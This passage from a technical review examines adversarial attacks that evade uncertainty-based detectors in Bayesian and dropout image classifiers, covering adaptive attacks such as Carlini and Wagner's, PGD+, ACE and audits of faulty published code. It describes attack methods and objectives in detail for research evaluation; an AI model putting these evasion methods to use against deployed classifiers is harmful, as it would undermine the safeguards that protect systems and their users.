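On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, AEGIS reached an AUROC of 96.1% for FGSM and 94.2% for PGD. It did less well on attacks that rotate or distort the image (88.3%) and on a combination of PGD with such changes that was not used in training (86.5%). Replacing the evidential output with an ordinary softmax lowered the overall AUROC from 92.1% to 85.8%. Boughdiri and colleagues say that they trained the evidential network only on clean images, which is puzzling because it has to distinguish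 five kinds of attack.

Boughdiri and colleagues assume an attacker with complete access to the classifier, but they report no attack that tries to keep the five stability measures normal or to raise the evidence for "clean". The unfamiliar attacks and those transferred from other networks test whether the detector generalises, not whether it withstands an attacker who knows how it works.

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whether a set of inputs, taken as a whole, differs from a reference set of clean images. They combine two statistics. The first compares how widely the classifier's features spread within each set. With the similarity function they use, the spread is one minus the average similarity between two different images. For the second, they add Gaussian noise to each image many times and compare how the features respond. To set the threshold, they repeatedly shuffle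 images between the two sets and record how large the combined statistic becomes by chance, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%. They call the two statistics global and local uncertainty, but the classifier is an ordinary network and neither statistic involves a posterior.

Of the four detectors described here from 2021 onwards, USAD did best against an attack aimed at it. Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the test statistic small. The table shows how often each test flagged a set containing only attacked CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

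| Test | 10 images, PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread alone | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

Feature spread detected ordinary PGD attacks perfectly, but its performance collapsed when the attacker targeted it. The response to noise was a much weaker detector against ordinary PGD, but its performance dropped far less when it was targeted. Ranking the two by their results against PGD would have favoured the one that is easier to evade.

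Unlike single-image detectors, USAD tests a set of images together, so it can miss an attack when most of the set is clean. When 10 of 50 images were attacked with ordinary PGD, it raised the alarm only 35% of the time. An attacker who needs one successful image can therefore send it among many clean ones. Even when USAD raises the alarm, it doesn't identify which images to reject, so it could warn an operator of a sustained attack but couldn't replace the rejection rule.

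### What a non-adaptive test can establish

Under Tramèr's strict measure, a system has to handle every allowed change to an image. A non-adaptive attack tries only changes chosen without regard to the detector, so its detection rate is an upper limit on the rate against an attacker who tries to evade the detector. Poor results are therefore more informative than good ones. For example, the standard PGD attack on ImageNet already gets past detection based on softmax variance from a dropout network, so ruling out that defence doesn't require an adaptive attack.

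Good results in these tests show only that the detector would catch an attacker who does not try to evade it. Such attackers may well exist, since someone could build adversarial images on their own network and send them to a service without knowing that it has a detector. Deng and colleagues tested something close to this by creating attacks on a different, deeper ResNet. LiBRe's AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 1. Feature variance in a dropout network, which had been nearly perfect against most direct iterative attacks, scored only 0.61 to 0.72.

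Even when attackers ignore the detector, the result depends on attack settings they choose for other reasons. An attacker might run BIM for extra steps simply to make the wrong label more reliable. On CIFAR-10, the extra steps reduced the share of images with increased dropout variance from 83% to 4%.

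## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty score

A non-adaptive attack can lower a detector's uncertainty score without targeting it, as the extra BIM steps did on CIFAR-10. The designer of an adaptive attack, which does target the score, has to find a quantity that gradient descent can reduce.

### Designing an adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner test each detector against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists, so the attack is non-adaptive. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained parameters nor the exact training data.

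A perfect-knowledge attack needs a differentiable function that is smallest when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner found the choice of function critical, because the most obvious one often makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

Each network sampled from a Bayesian posterior gives its own prediction, so the attacker has to choose whether to raise the loss of the averaged prediction, $L(\bar p, y)$, or the average of the sampled networks' losses. An attacker who averages the networks' gradients is using the second, perhaps without noticing. Feng and colleagues recommend the loss of the averaged prediction, at least when the loss is convex.

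Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$L(\bar p, y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L(p_i, y).$$

The classifier takes its label from $\bar p$, so the attacker wants to raise the left-hand side. The average of the losses is only an upper bound on it, and raising an upper bound guarantees nothing. Two invented outcomes for two networks and two classes show the problem:

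| Probability of the right label in the two networks | Averaged prediction | Loss of the averaged prediction | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% and 0.5% | 50.2% | 0.69 | 2.65 |
| 40% and 40% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The classifier still gets the label right in the top row but not in the bottom row. An attacker who maximises the average of the networks' losses would choose the top row anyway, because one network's very large loss raises that average so much.

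The gradients differ in the same way. If $p_{iy}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the true label, then

$$\nabla L(\bar p, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{p_{iy}}{\sum_j p_{jy}}\, \nabla L(p_i, y).$$

An attack that maximizes the loss of the networks' averaged prediction gives little weight to networks it has already fooled. Maximizing the average of their individual losses weights every network equally, so it can waste the perturbation on networks that are already fooled. The two objectives coincide when all the networks agree.

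The inequality is useful to an attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$. This attacker minimizes the loss towards $t$, and the average of the sampled networks' losses is an upper bound on the loss of their averaged prediction, so lowering the first limits the second. The average of the losses is also the more demanding objective. It approaches zero only if every sampled network confidently outputs $t$, which also removes the disagreement that an epistemic detector relies on.

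Neither target works if the gradients vanish, which can happen when a network is extremely confident. Feng and colleagues advise monitoring the size of the gradients throughout the attack. If the model still seems robust, they suggest attacking a deterministic network whose parameters are taken from the posterior, or several fixed samples.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout uncertainty

The best-known adaptive attack on a Bayesian detector is Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout score that Feinman and colleagues proposed. Carlini and Wagner calculated the score as the sum of the variances of the class probabilities over 30 dropout passes. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples at a false positive rate below 1%.

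They then turned to their own C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$. It minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. The term $\ell$ falls as the logit of $t$ rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once it exceeds that logit by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and producing the wrong label.

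When this attack did not target the detector, the detector caught 75% of the examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The rates were probably this high partly because the attack tends to make small changes, which leave the image close to a class boundary.

For the first adaptive attempt, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class. They gave it the logit

$$\big(1 + U(x) - \tau\big)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i,$$

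where $U$ is the dropout score and $\tau$ the threshold. The extra class wins exactly when the score exceeds the threshold, so an image that reaches label $t$ in this enlarged classifier should also pass the detector. The same construction had broken other detectors, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the examples.

Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the optimisation. The score $U$ is computed from probabilities rather than logits, and probabilities can change by several orders of magnitude. No single value of $c$ balances the objective over that range, so gradient descent rarely found a good adversarial example, and the detector would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there.

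Their second attempt left $U$ out altogether. They fixed $K$ networks, each with different units switched off, and minimised the sum of the ordinary losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If all $K$ networks output $t$ and $K is large enough, new dropout samples will very probably output $t$ too, and their predictions will vary little. Because of the cap at $-\kappa$, the attack gains nothing by pushing an already fooled network further, so it concentrates on the networks it has not yet fooled. This attack had a 98% success rate.

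Evading detection required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the mean Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest distortion that any of the ten defences they tested required, although they report 3.81 for the density estimate that Feinman and colleagues also proposed. On CIFAR-10, the length rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change remained imperceptible. For comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel value permits a Euclidean length of up to 1.74.

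The attack also worked with limited knowledge of the target network. Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different subsets of MNIST, built adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. The success rate was 90%, and it rose to 98% when they allowed 15% more distortion. They argue that an attacker who can't predict which units dropout will switch off has to find changes that fool many networks, and that such changes tend to fool separately trained networks too.

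They counted the extra distortion as a partial success for the defence because it made a perfect-knowledge attack nearly as hard as an attack on an unseen model. They considered dropout randomisation the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and the most promising direction for future work. Even so, their examples evaded the detector on CIFAR-10 without any visible change.

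The attack should also work against scores other than softmax variance, because confident agreement on $t$ lowers mutual information and total uncertainty too. However, Carlini and Wagner tested only the variance, so the distortion needed to evade a mutual-information threshold has not been measured.

### Confident examples built on a Gaussian process

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the attacker's two goals as explicit constraints. They looked for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies

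$$\text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x),$$

where the confidence is in the wrong label. A solution is at least as unsuspicious as the original image.

The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly for this kind of optimisation to work well, so the attack targeted a Gaussian process classifier instead. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a distribution over functions rather than over network weights, and its uncertainty varies smoothly with the input. Gaussian processes scale badly with the amount of training data, so the experiments used only 750 training examples and two-class tasks: spam detection, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of FashionMNIST items.

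The attack succeeded on every example, although confidence often ended at about 0.948, just short of the target. Lowering the uncertainty as well as raising the confidence required only slightly larger perturbations. The average perturbation per feature rose from 0.029 without the uncertainty constraint to 0.030 with it for 3s and 8s, and from 0.006 to 0.008 for spam.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the same examples to a Bayesian neural network that the attack had never used. Its accuracy fell significantly, and its uncertainty was often low on the examples it got wrong. For comparison, they built C&W examples on an ordinary neural network, and the Bayesian network was generally uncertain about those it mislabelled. An attacker therefore seems more likely to evade detection by preparing examples on a Bayesian stand-in than on an ordinary network.

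They conclude that such uncertainty measures can't serve as a defence. Their evidence is a set of histograms on small two-class problems, without detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. The histograms show that many evasive examples transfer, but not how many a well-chosen threshold would still detect.

### Changing the confidence but not the label

An attacker can also damage a rejection rule without causing any new misclassifications. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that makes a classifier less confident on inputs it labels correctly and more confident on inputs it already gets wrong. A company that monitors its model's accuracy would see no change. In the paper's example, a lender approves only the applicants its model most confidently rates as creditworthy, and an attacker wants it to approve people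 who will default.

The attack, called ACE, takes one step along the sign of the gradient of the confidence score $\kappa$:

1. If the classifier is right, subtract $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa)$ from the image. If it is wrong, add it.
2. If the label stays the same, keep the altered image.
3. If the label changes, halve $\epsilon$ and try again, up to 15 times.

Attacks on the uncertainty score need only small perturbations because they don't have to push any image across a class boundary. On ImageNet, after a white-box attack on one standard network with perturbations limited to 0.005 (about 1.3 steps of an 8-bit pixel), almost all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

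Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked dropout networks, with total uncertainty over 30 passes as the score. The attacker had no access to the network and calculated the gradients on an ensemble of other models. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate on accepted images. The last column gives the classifier's overall error rate, which is the area a random ranking would produce.

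| Network and score | No attack | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.05 | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ordinary confidence | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| VGG16, ordinary confidence | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| VGG16, dropout entropy | 8.6% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 26.8% |

At the larger limit, dropout entropy ranked images hardly better than chance, but the ordinary network's confidence ranked them worse than chance, so dropout helped a little. Using 10 passes instead of 30 made almost no difference.

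In white-box tests on dropout, Galil and El-Yaniv compared attacks on the entropy over many dropout passes, which is the score the system uses, with attacks on the confidence of a single pass with dropout turned off. Attacking the entropy worked slightly better for very small changes to the input, but attacking the single-pass confidence worked significantly better for larger ones. For those larger changes, as in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, attacking the detector's own formula was not the best way to evade it.

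A practical weakness of ACE is that the attacker needs to know each image's true label to decide whether to raise or lower the uncertainty score, though another accurate model could provide a good guess.

Researchers disagree about which methods best withstand such attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles of separately trained networks more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient than smaller ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found ensembles the least robust of the methods it compared and Monte Carlo dropout generally the most robust. Differences between the attacks may explain the conflict. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE, shifts confidence in opposite directions for correct and incorrect predictions. The 2023 attacks distort the uncertainty whether or not the prediction is correct, and the paper leaves attacks that lower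 confidence to future work.

### PGD+: the label first, then the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to defeat both the classifier and the rejection rule. It has two stages:

1. Run 40 steps of PGD to raise the loss of the averaged prediction, with the network's own original prediction as the label to move away from.
2. From the resulting image, run 40 more steps to lower total uncertainty, while keeping every pixel within the limit around the original image.

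Each step in the second stage has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x H(\bar p(x^{t}))\right)\right).$$

They estimate $\bar p$ from 10 posterior samples at every step and found no need for more. Unlike ACE, the attack doesn't require the true label, because it starts from the network's own prediction.

The order of the stages matters because entropy is usually higher at a class boundary than on either side of it. Searching for lower entropy from a clean image would tend to make the network more certain of the correct label, while searching from an image that has already crossed the boundary tends to lead further into the wrong class. So if the first stage fails to move an image across the boundary, the second stage could undo the attack.

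Feng and colleagues found PGD+ stronger than 80 PGD steps aimed at the label alone, and stronger than PGD aimed at a weighted sum of the two goals. A weighted sum has to balance two quantities of different sizes at every step, and Carlini and Wagner's first attempt failed because of this difficulty. In most of Feng and colleagues' tests, PGD+ lowered selective accuracy more than PGD did.

The gradients shrank during a 40-step PGD attack on Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs network, so a variant called TransferPGD+ changes the first stage. It first attacks the same network with dropout turned off, then turns dropout back on and spends 40 steps lowering the uncertainty. The deterministic network only supplies usable gradients, much like the single pass in the ACE experiments.

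### Steering the whole predictive distribution

PGD+ lowers one number. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua let the attacker specify the result in more detail. Their point attack moves any average over the model's predictions, such as the expected value of a house, towards a chosen target. Their distribution attack chooses an entire target distribution $\pi_A$ over the labels and minimises

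$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\right] = -\sum_y \pi_A(y) \log \bar p_y(x') + \text{constant}.$$

If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one label $t$, this is the loss of the averaged prediction with $t$ as the target label. If $\pi_A$ is uniform, the attack raises total uncertainty instead.

The gradient contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior. Estimating both from one small sample gives a biased gradient, even if the estimate of each average is unbiased. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by adding randomly chosen corrections from larger samples, whose errors cancel on average. This makes the method more rigorous, but an attacker may not need the correction, since Feng and colleagues broke larger networks with 10 samples and no correction.

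#### The retention curve on MNIST and notMNIST

For classification, Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten units and a variational approximation to the posterior. They then mixed equal numbers of MNIST digits and notMNIST images, which show the letters A to J. The network can't label a letter correctly, so a useful uncertainty score should make it reject the letters and keep the digits.

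The attacks raised entropy on the digits and lowered it on the letters. A change with a Euclidean length of 0.5 nearly erased the difference in entropy between the two groups. Carlini and Wagner needed a much larger change, with a length of 2.05, to alter the label of an MNIST digit on an ordinary network, although Arce and colleagues attacked a much smaller model.

They then kept the fraction of images with the lowest entropy and measured accuracy on those, which gives a selective accuracy curve read from right to left. Without an attack, accuracy was high when they kept few images, because most of those images were digits. After the attack, accuracy dropped sharply at every retention level.

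This experiment tests the detection of foreign images, and the attack isn't designed to change any digit's label. The attacker also controls every input, including the digits that legitimate users would send. An attacker who could alter only their own images could lower the entropy of the letters but couldn't raise the entropy of other people's digits.

Both the point attack and the distribution attack raised entropy more easily than they lowered it. A plausible reason is that a confident digit only has to reach a class boundary to become uncertain, whereas an uncertain letter has to move well inside a class to become confident. If this holds more widely, causing false alarms is easier than hiding an attack. However, the attacks raised entropy on digits and lowered it on letters, so the two directions were not compared on the same images.

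Other researchers did manage to lower uncertainty on foreign images. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an example in which a network's confidence rose from about 50% to over 90%. In the same experiments, however, increasing the perturbation limit for an ensemble tested on SVHN raised entropy instead of lowering it, which fits the difficulty Arce and colleagues found.

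#### What the attacker can change in a regression

A linear regression makes it clear which part of the uncertainty an attacker can influence. With known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction at $x$ is

$$x^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x + \sigma^2,$$

where $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of training data. The first term is epistemic and depends on the input. The second is aleatoric, and no change to the input affects it.

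Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple this variance while keeping the mean fixed. With only 10 training examples, the attack raised the variance by moving inputs away from the data. With 1,000 examples and two independent features, the epistemic term was too small for the attack to have any effect. The attack worked again with 1,000 examples when the two features had a correlation of about 0.98. Strongly correlated data lie close to a line, so even a large training set provides little information about the region away from that line.

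In a classifier, the aleatoric part also depends on the input, so the attacker has more freedom than in this regression.

#### Attackers with limited knowledge

Arce and colleagues also tested attackers who lacked some information, but only on regression. In their test, a winery alters the measurements it reports so that a small Bayesian network will overvalue its wine. The true measurements give an expected profit of about 1.4 and the winery wants 3, so the attack starts about 1.6 short. The table shows the remaining gap when the Euclidean limit on the alterations is 0.5.

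| What the attacker lacks | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Close to 0 |
| The network's architecture | Close to 0 |
| The 4 least predictive of the 11 features | 0.43 |
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 4 most predictive features | 1.36 |

Arce and colleagues describe the last attack as still reasonably effective, but it closed only about 24% of the gap. When the attack targeted a whole distribution with a higher mean and a wider spread, only the loss of the most predictive features seriously weakened it.

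The attacker did less well in an experiment on simpler data. In a linear regression, Arce and colleagues gave the attacker a different dataset from the same source and a different prior. Small attacks on the mean still worked almost as well as with full knowledge, but attacks meant to raise the variance failed at every perturbation size. Limiting the attacker's knowledge may protect uncertainty better than it protects the prediction, at least in regression. The transfer results of Carlini and Wagner and of Grosse and colleagues suggest the opposite for classifiers.

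### Attacks on mutual information itself

Few published attacks target mutual information directly, and there seem to be none from 2025 or 2026. Arce and colleagues note that systematic attacks on predictive uncertainty of any kind are scarce. Their methods work through the averaged prediction, which doesn't determine mutual information. Feng and colleagues used PGD+ to attack only total uncertainty, because they had found no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty for detection.

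The closest attempts are older. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) argue that an attacker facing an uncertainty-based detector must change the predicted label without changing measures like entropy and mutual information. They studied Prior Networks, in which a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. This imitates an ensemble and allows mutual information to be calculated from a formula, without sampling.

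To score such attacks, they define a joint success rate, the fraction of inputs on which the attack both changes the label and evades the detector. They report it at the threshold where it equals the fraction of clean inputs rejected. A joint success rate of 20%, for example, means the detector also rejects 20% of clean inputs. The measure rightly excludes images that evade the detector but keep their original label. But the threshold depends on the attack, and few users would accept a false alarm rate as high as 20%.

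Malinin and Gales found that evasive attacks on Prior Networks were difficult to construct when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and failed entirely when the attacker had no access to the model. Their follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), makes the more cautious claim that a successful adaptive attack took more computation against Prior Networks than against Monte Carlo dropout. Both results are for networks trained to be uncertain about particular inputs, so they are weak evidence about the mutual information of an ordinary Bayesian network. A better-designed attack might also need little computation.

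Attackers can use the gradient of epistemic uncertainty. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) changes images in the direction that raises this uncertainty, and flips labels almost as often as attacks on the loss do. Following both gradients at once worked better than following either alone. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) uses mutual information to choose which regions of an image to alter. Neither attack is designed to evade a detector, and the first should make detection easier because it raises epistemic uncertainty. An attacker could instead reverse the sign of the gradient to lower the uncertainty and evade detection.

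A dedicated attack may often be unnecessary, because a PGD+ attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough evades both kinds of score. A direct attack would be useful mainly when the perturbation limit is too tight for that. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x I = \nabla_x H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_x H(p_i).$$

An attacker can lower mutual information by making either the averaged prediction more certain or the individual networks less certain. The second method can leave total uncertainty high, so a detector that checked total uncertainty as well as mutual information could still catch the image.

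## Re-running the published code

The main empirical case for preferring epistemic to total uncertainty is one experiment, Smith and Gal's test on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues re-ran the published code and found three faults. They also examined papers claiming that Bayesian networks still classify inputs correctly under attack. For claims about both detection and classification, they included every paper they knew of that had public code and that nobody had already refuted.

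### Three faults in the cats-and-dogs code

One fault in Smith and Gal's code is that it left the batch normalisation layers in training mode. These layers rescale a network's internal values by their mean and spread. In training mode, they calculate these statistics from the current batch of images. At test time they should use fixed statistics stored from training, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the others in its batch. Smith and Gal probably chose training mode to keep dropout on, because Keras, the software library they used, controls both with a single switch. The code also processed the clean, noisy and attacked images separately, so each group had its own statistics, and the uncertainty scores could differ between groups for that reason alone. A detector in use would not have this advantage, because the attacked images would not already be sorted into their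 own batch.

Another fault affected the noisy images, which Smith and Gal had included among the inputs a detector should accept. The network takes pixel values from 0 to 255, shifted so that the average colour is near zero. After adding noise to the shifted images, the code clipped every value to the range from 0 to 1. Negative values became 0 and nearly all positive ones became 1. Because the network's inputs normally span 255 units, the clipped images were almost uniform grey and nearly alike. Feng and colleagues found that the network had very low epistemic uncertainty on them.

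The noisy images were easy negatives, so they raised the AUROC without improving the detection of attacks. If half the negatives are clean and half are noisy, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROC against the clean images and the AUROC against the noisy ones. Suppose that epistemic uncertainty is lower on every noisy image than on any attacked one, but cannot separate attacked images from clean ones at all. The AUROC is then 1 against the noisy images and 0.5 against the clean ones, which gives 0.75 overall. The best AUROC that Smith and Gal reported for epistemic uncertainty over all attacked images was 0.728.

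The clipping may also explain why so many natural images in the original test had high total but low epistemic uncertainty. A grey image would have this combination if every dropout network gave the same uncertain prediction for it. The noisy images would then have lowered the AUROC of total uncertainty and raised that of epistemic uncertainty. This is a conjecture, since Feng and colleagues describe only the epistemic scores of these images. It also can't be the whole explanation, because some AUROCs for total uncertainty were low even against the clean images alone. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, an overall AUROC of 0.071, for example, implies an AUROC of at most about 0.14 against the clean ones.

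The misleading ROC curves looked even better once Feng and colleagues fixed the batch normalisation, so that fault seems to have partly hidden the effect of the clipping. A plausible reason is that, in training mode, the layers divide their inputs by the spread within the batch. When the images are nearly identical, that spread is tiny, and dividing by it would restore some of the differences between them.

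The remaining fault weakened the attack. The dropout network already ended in a softmax, but the attack library was designed for raw scores (logits) and applied a second one. For two classes, this turns probabilities of 100% and 0% into 73% and 27%. The loss then changes less with the network's real confidence, so its gradient is smaller. A weaker attack could make the detector look better by leaving images close to the boundary between the classes, where uncertainty is high.

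The extra softmax probably mattered less for cats and dogs than for problems with more classes. With two classes, the loss still falls whenever the probability of the right label rises, so the gradient changes only in size, whereas with ten classes its direction changes too. Smith and Gal's attacks depend only on the gradient's direction, so for cats and dogs their steps would change only where the gradient became small enough for rounding errors to matter.

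### The corrected curves

With the faults fixed, Feng and colleagues attacked the network again with perturbations of up to 10/255 and plotted selective accuracy for both kinds of uncertainty. Their weakest attack was ten-step PGD. The curves stayed essentially flat or fell slightly as the rejection rate rose. Epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

PGD40 lowered the curves further. The strongest attack, TransferPGD+, starts from images that fool the network without dropout. It cut accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector.

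Feng and colleagues give no corrected AUROC to replace the original 0.728, because they consider AUROC and average selective accuracy incomparable. A flat selective accuracy curve does not by itself imply an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of the attacked images, so that the test set is 50% clean, 25% attacked but still correctly classified, and 25% attacked and misclassified. A detector could first reject all the failed attacks and a third of the successful ones, in random order, and then rank the remaining images, including all the clean ones, at random. Accuracy on the retained images would stay at 75% throughout, but the AUROC would be 0.83.

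This gap between the two measures closes as the attack gets stronger. When the model misclassifies nearly every attacked image and correctly classifies nearly every clean one, a falling curve means that the detector rejects clean images first. The results under PGD40 and TransferPGD+ are therefore better evidence against the detector than the flat curves under the weakest attack.

### How far the correction reaches

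The corrected comparison removes the best published evidence for epistemic uncertainty, but it is too narrow to show that total uncertainty is always as good. It covers one two-class dataset and one network, which used dropout only right before its last layer. Feng and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on networks sampled with HMC, whose disagreement should reflect the posterior much better than dropout does.

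Smith and Gal themselves doubted that dropout alone would be a convincing defence. They called it a crude approximation that considerably underestimates uncertainty, and expected better approximations to make networks harder to fool. The audit did not test that expectation for epistemic uncertainty. Its findings also don't affect their experiments on blended MNIST digits, which did not use the cats-and-dogs code.

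An older experiment by Malinin and Gales gives some independent evidence about epistemic uncertainty under a white-box attack designed to evade the detector. On an ordinary network, attacked and real images had the same distribution of entropy. On a Monte Carlo dropout network, they had almost the same distribution of mutual information, so mutual information gave almost no protection. The experiment does not compare the two scores on a single network.

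Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They trained ensembles of ten networks on four sets of small colour images and tested many uncertainty scores. When they rejected up to half of the ordinary test images, average accuracy was 90.2% with total uncertainty and 90.1% with mutual information, compared with 83.0% for a baseline. Total and aleatoric uncertainty were better at detecting images from a different dataset than the epistemic measures, which came first in only one of 16 pairs of datasets.

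They suggest that these datasets may contain little noise. If so, the result fits Smith and Gal's argument about ambiguity, since total uncertainty causes few extra false alarms when few clean images are ambiguous. But when the ensemble had to distinguish clean CIFAR-10 images from versions with blur, noise and other damage, epistemic measures did better than total uncertainty at intermediate levels of damage and about equally well at the highest.

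Schweighofer and colleagues also ran FGSM and PGD against one specific network to see how the scores behave. They explicitly claim no robustness to these attacks. When an attack targets only one network, the other networks' predictions can still disagree with that network's, which should favour epistemic uncertainty. A stronger test would attack the ensemble's averaged prediction and compare both scores on the same images.

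### Audits of label robustness

Some researchers have claimed that a Bayesian network needs no detector because its averaged prediction already resists attack. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, supported this with a theorem about very large networks trained on unlimited data. The argument has three steps:

1. Such a network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold, so its loss has no gradient along the manifold. Any gradient must point directly away from it.
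2. For each network with such a gradient, there is another that fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient.
3. With a prior that does not favour either, both receive the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel in the average.

An attacker who follows the average gradient would then have no direction to move in. The theorem does not rule out nearby adversarial examples, because a function can be flat at one point and change sharply a short distance away.

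Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 MNIST digits with a perturbation limit of 0.1, using 250 posterior samples for each gradient. The HMC network labelled 97.0% of the digits correctly under PGD, but 85.0% when they moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. Random changes also did more damage than PGD in both tests on FashionMNIST.

Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as the theorem predicts. But the random changes stayed within the same limit as PGD, so the network's accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation was at most 85.0% on those digits. Accuracy under PGD was 97.0% because the attack was weak, whether or not vanished gradients were the reason.

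Feng and colleagues found several problems in the code that weakened the attack. The attack averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The networks also produced such large raw scores that numerical overflow set the gradient to zero for many images. The code also applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, this confines the loss to between 1.46 and 2.46 instead of letting it range from zero to infinity.

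To get usable gradients, they divided the raw scores by 100 while constructing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. The table gives the percentage of attacked MNIST digits that each network still labelled correctly.

| Network | Attack | Reported (limit 0.1) | Re-evaluated (limit 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
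| Mean-field | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Mean-field | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The drop from 97.0% to 2.19% is due to both the corrected code and a stronger attack, which could change each pixel three times as much and took 40 steps instead of 15. The networks fail at the limit researchers normally use for MNIST, but these results don't show how accurate they would be under a corrected attack with a limit of 0.1.

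Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code from Wicker and colleagues' work on training Bayesian networks with robustness guarantees. With these errors, an HMC network appeared to keep 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST at a limit of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues put the figure at around 6% without them.

#### The theory and its later version

Feng and colleagues object that the theorem does not seem to explain the published measurements, which were made on finite networks with faulty attacks. They do not dispute the theorem itself.

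The 2020 paper showed that each network has a counterpart with the opposite gradient. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) strengthened the theory by proving that the gradient pointing away from the data averages to zero for infinitely wide networks and data that lie on a flat surface.

They also point out that this gradient generally varies between sampled networks, even though its average is zero. They do not connect this to detection, but if the sampled networks have different slopes in a direction away from the data, their predictions should spread apart as an image moves that way, and epistemic uncertainty should rise. The theory therefore gives some support to the idea behind the detectors, at least for small steps away from the data in this idealised setting.

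The journal version, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), still reports that Bayesian networks are more robust than ordinary ones. The journal accepted it in March 2024, shortly before the audit appeared, so it contains no response. Its experiments still average the gradients over posterior samples. The results are more modest than those of 2020, although they come from different networks. At a limit of 0.1 on MNIST, Bortolussi and colleagues give these accuracies:

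| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| Mean-field | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |

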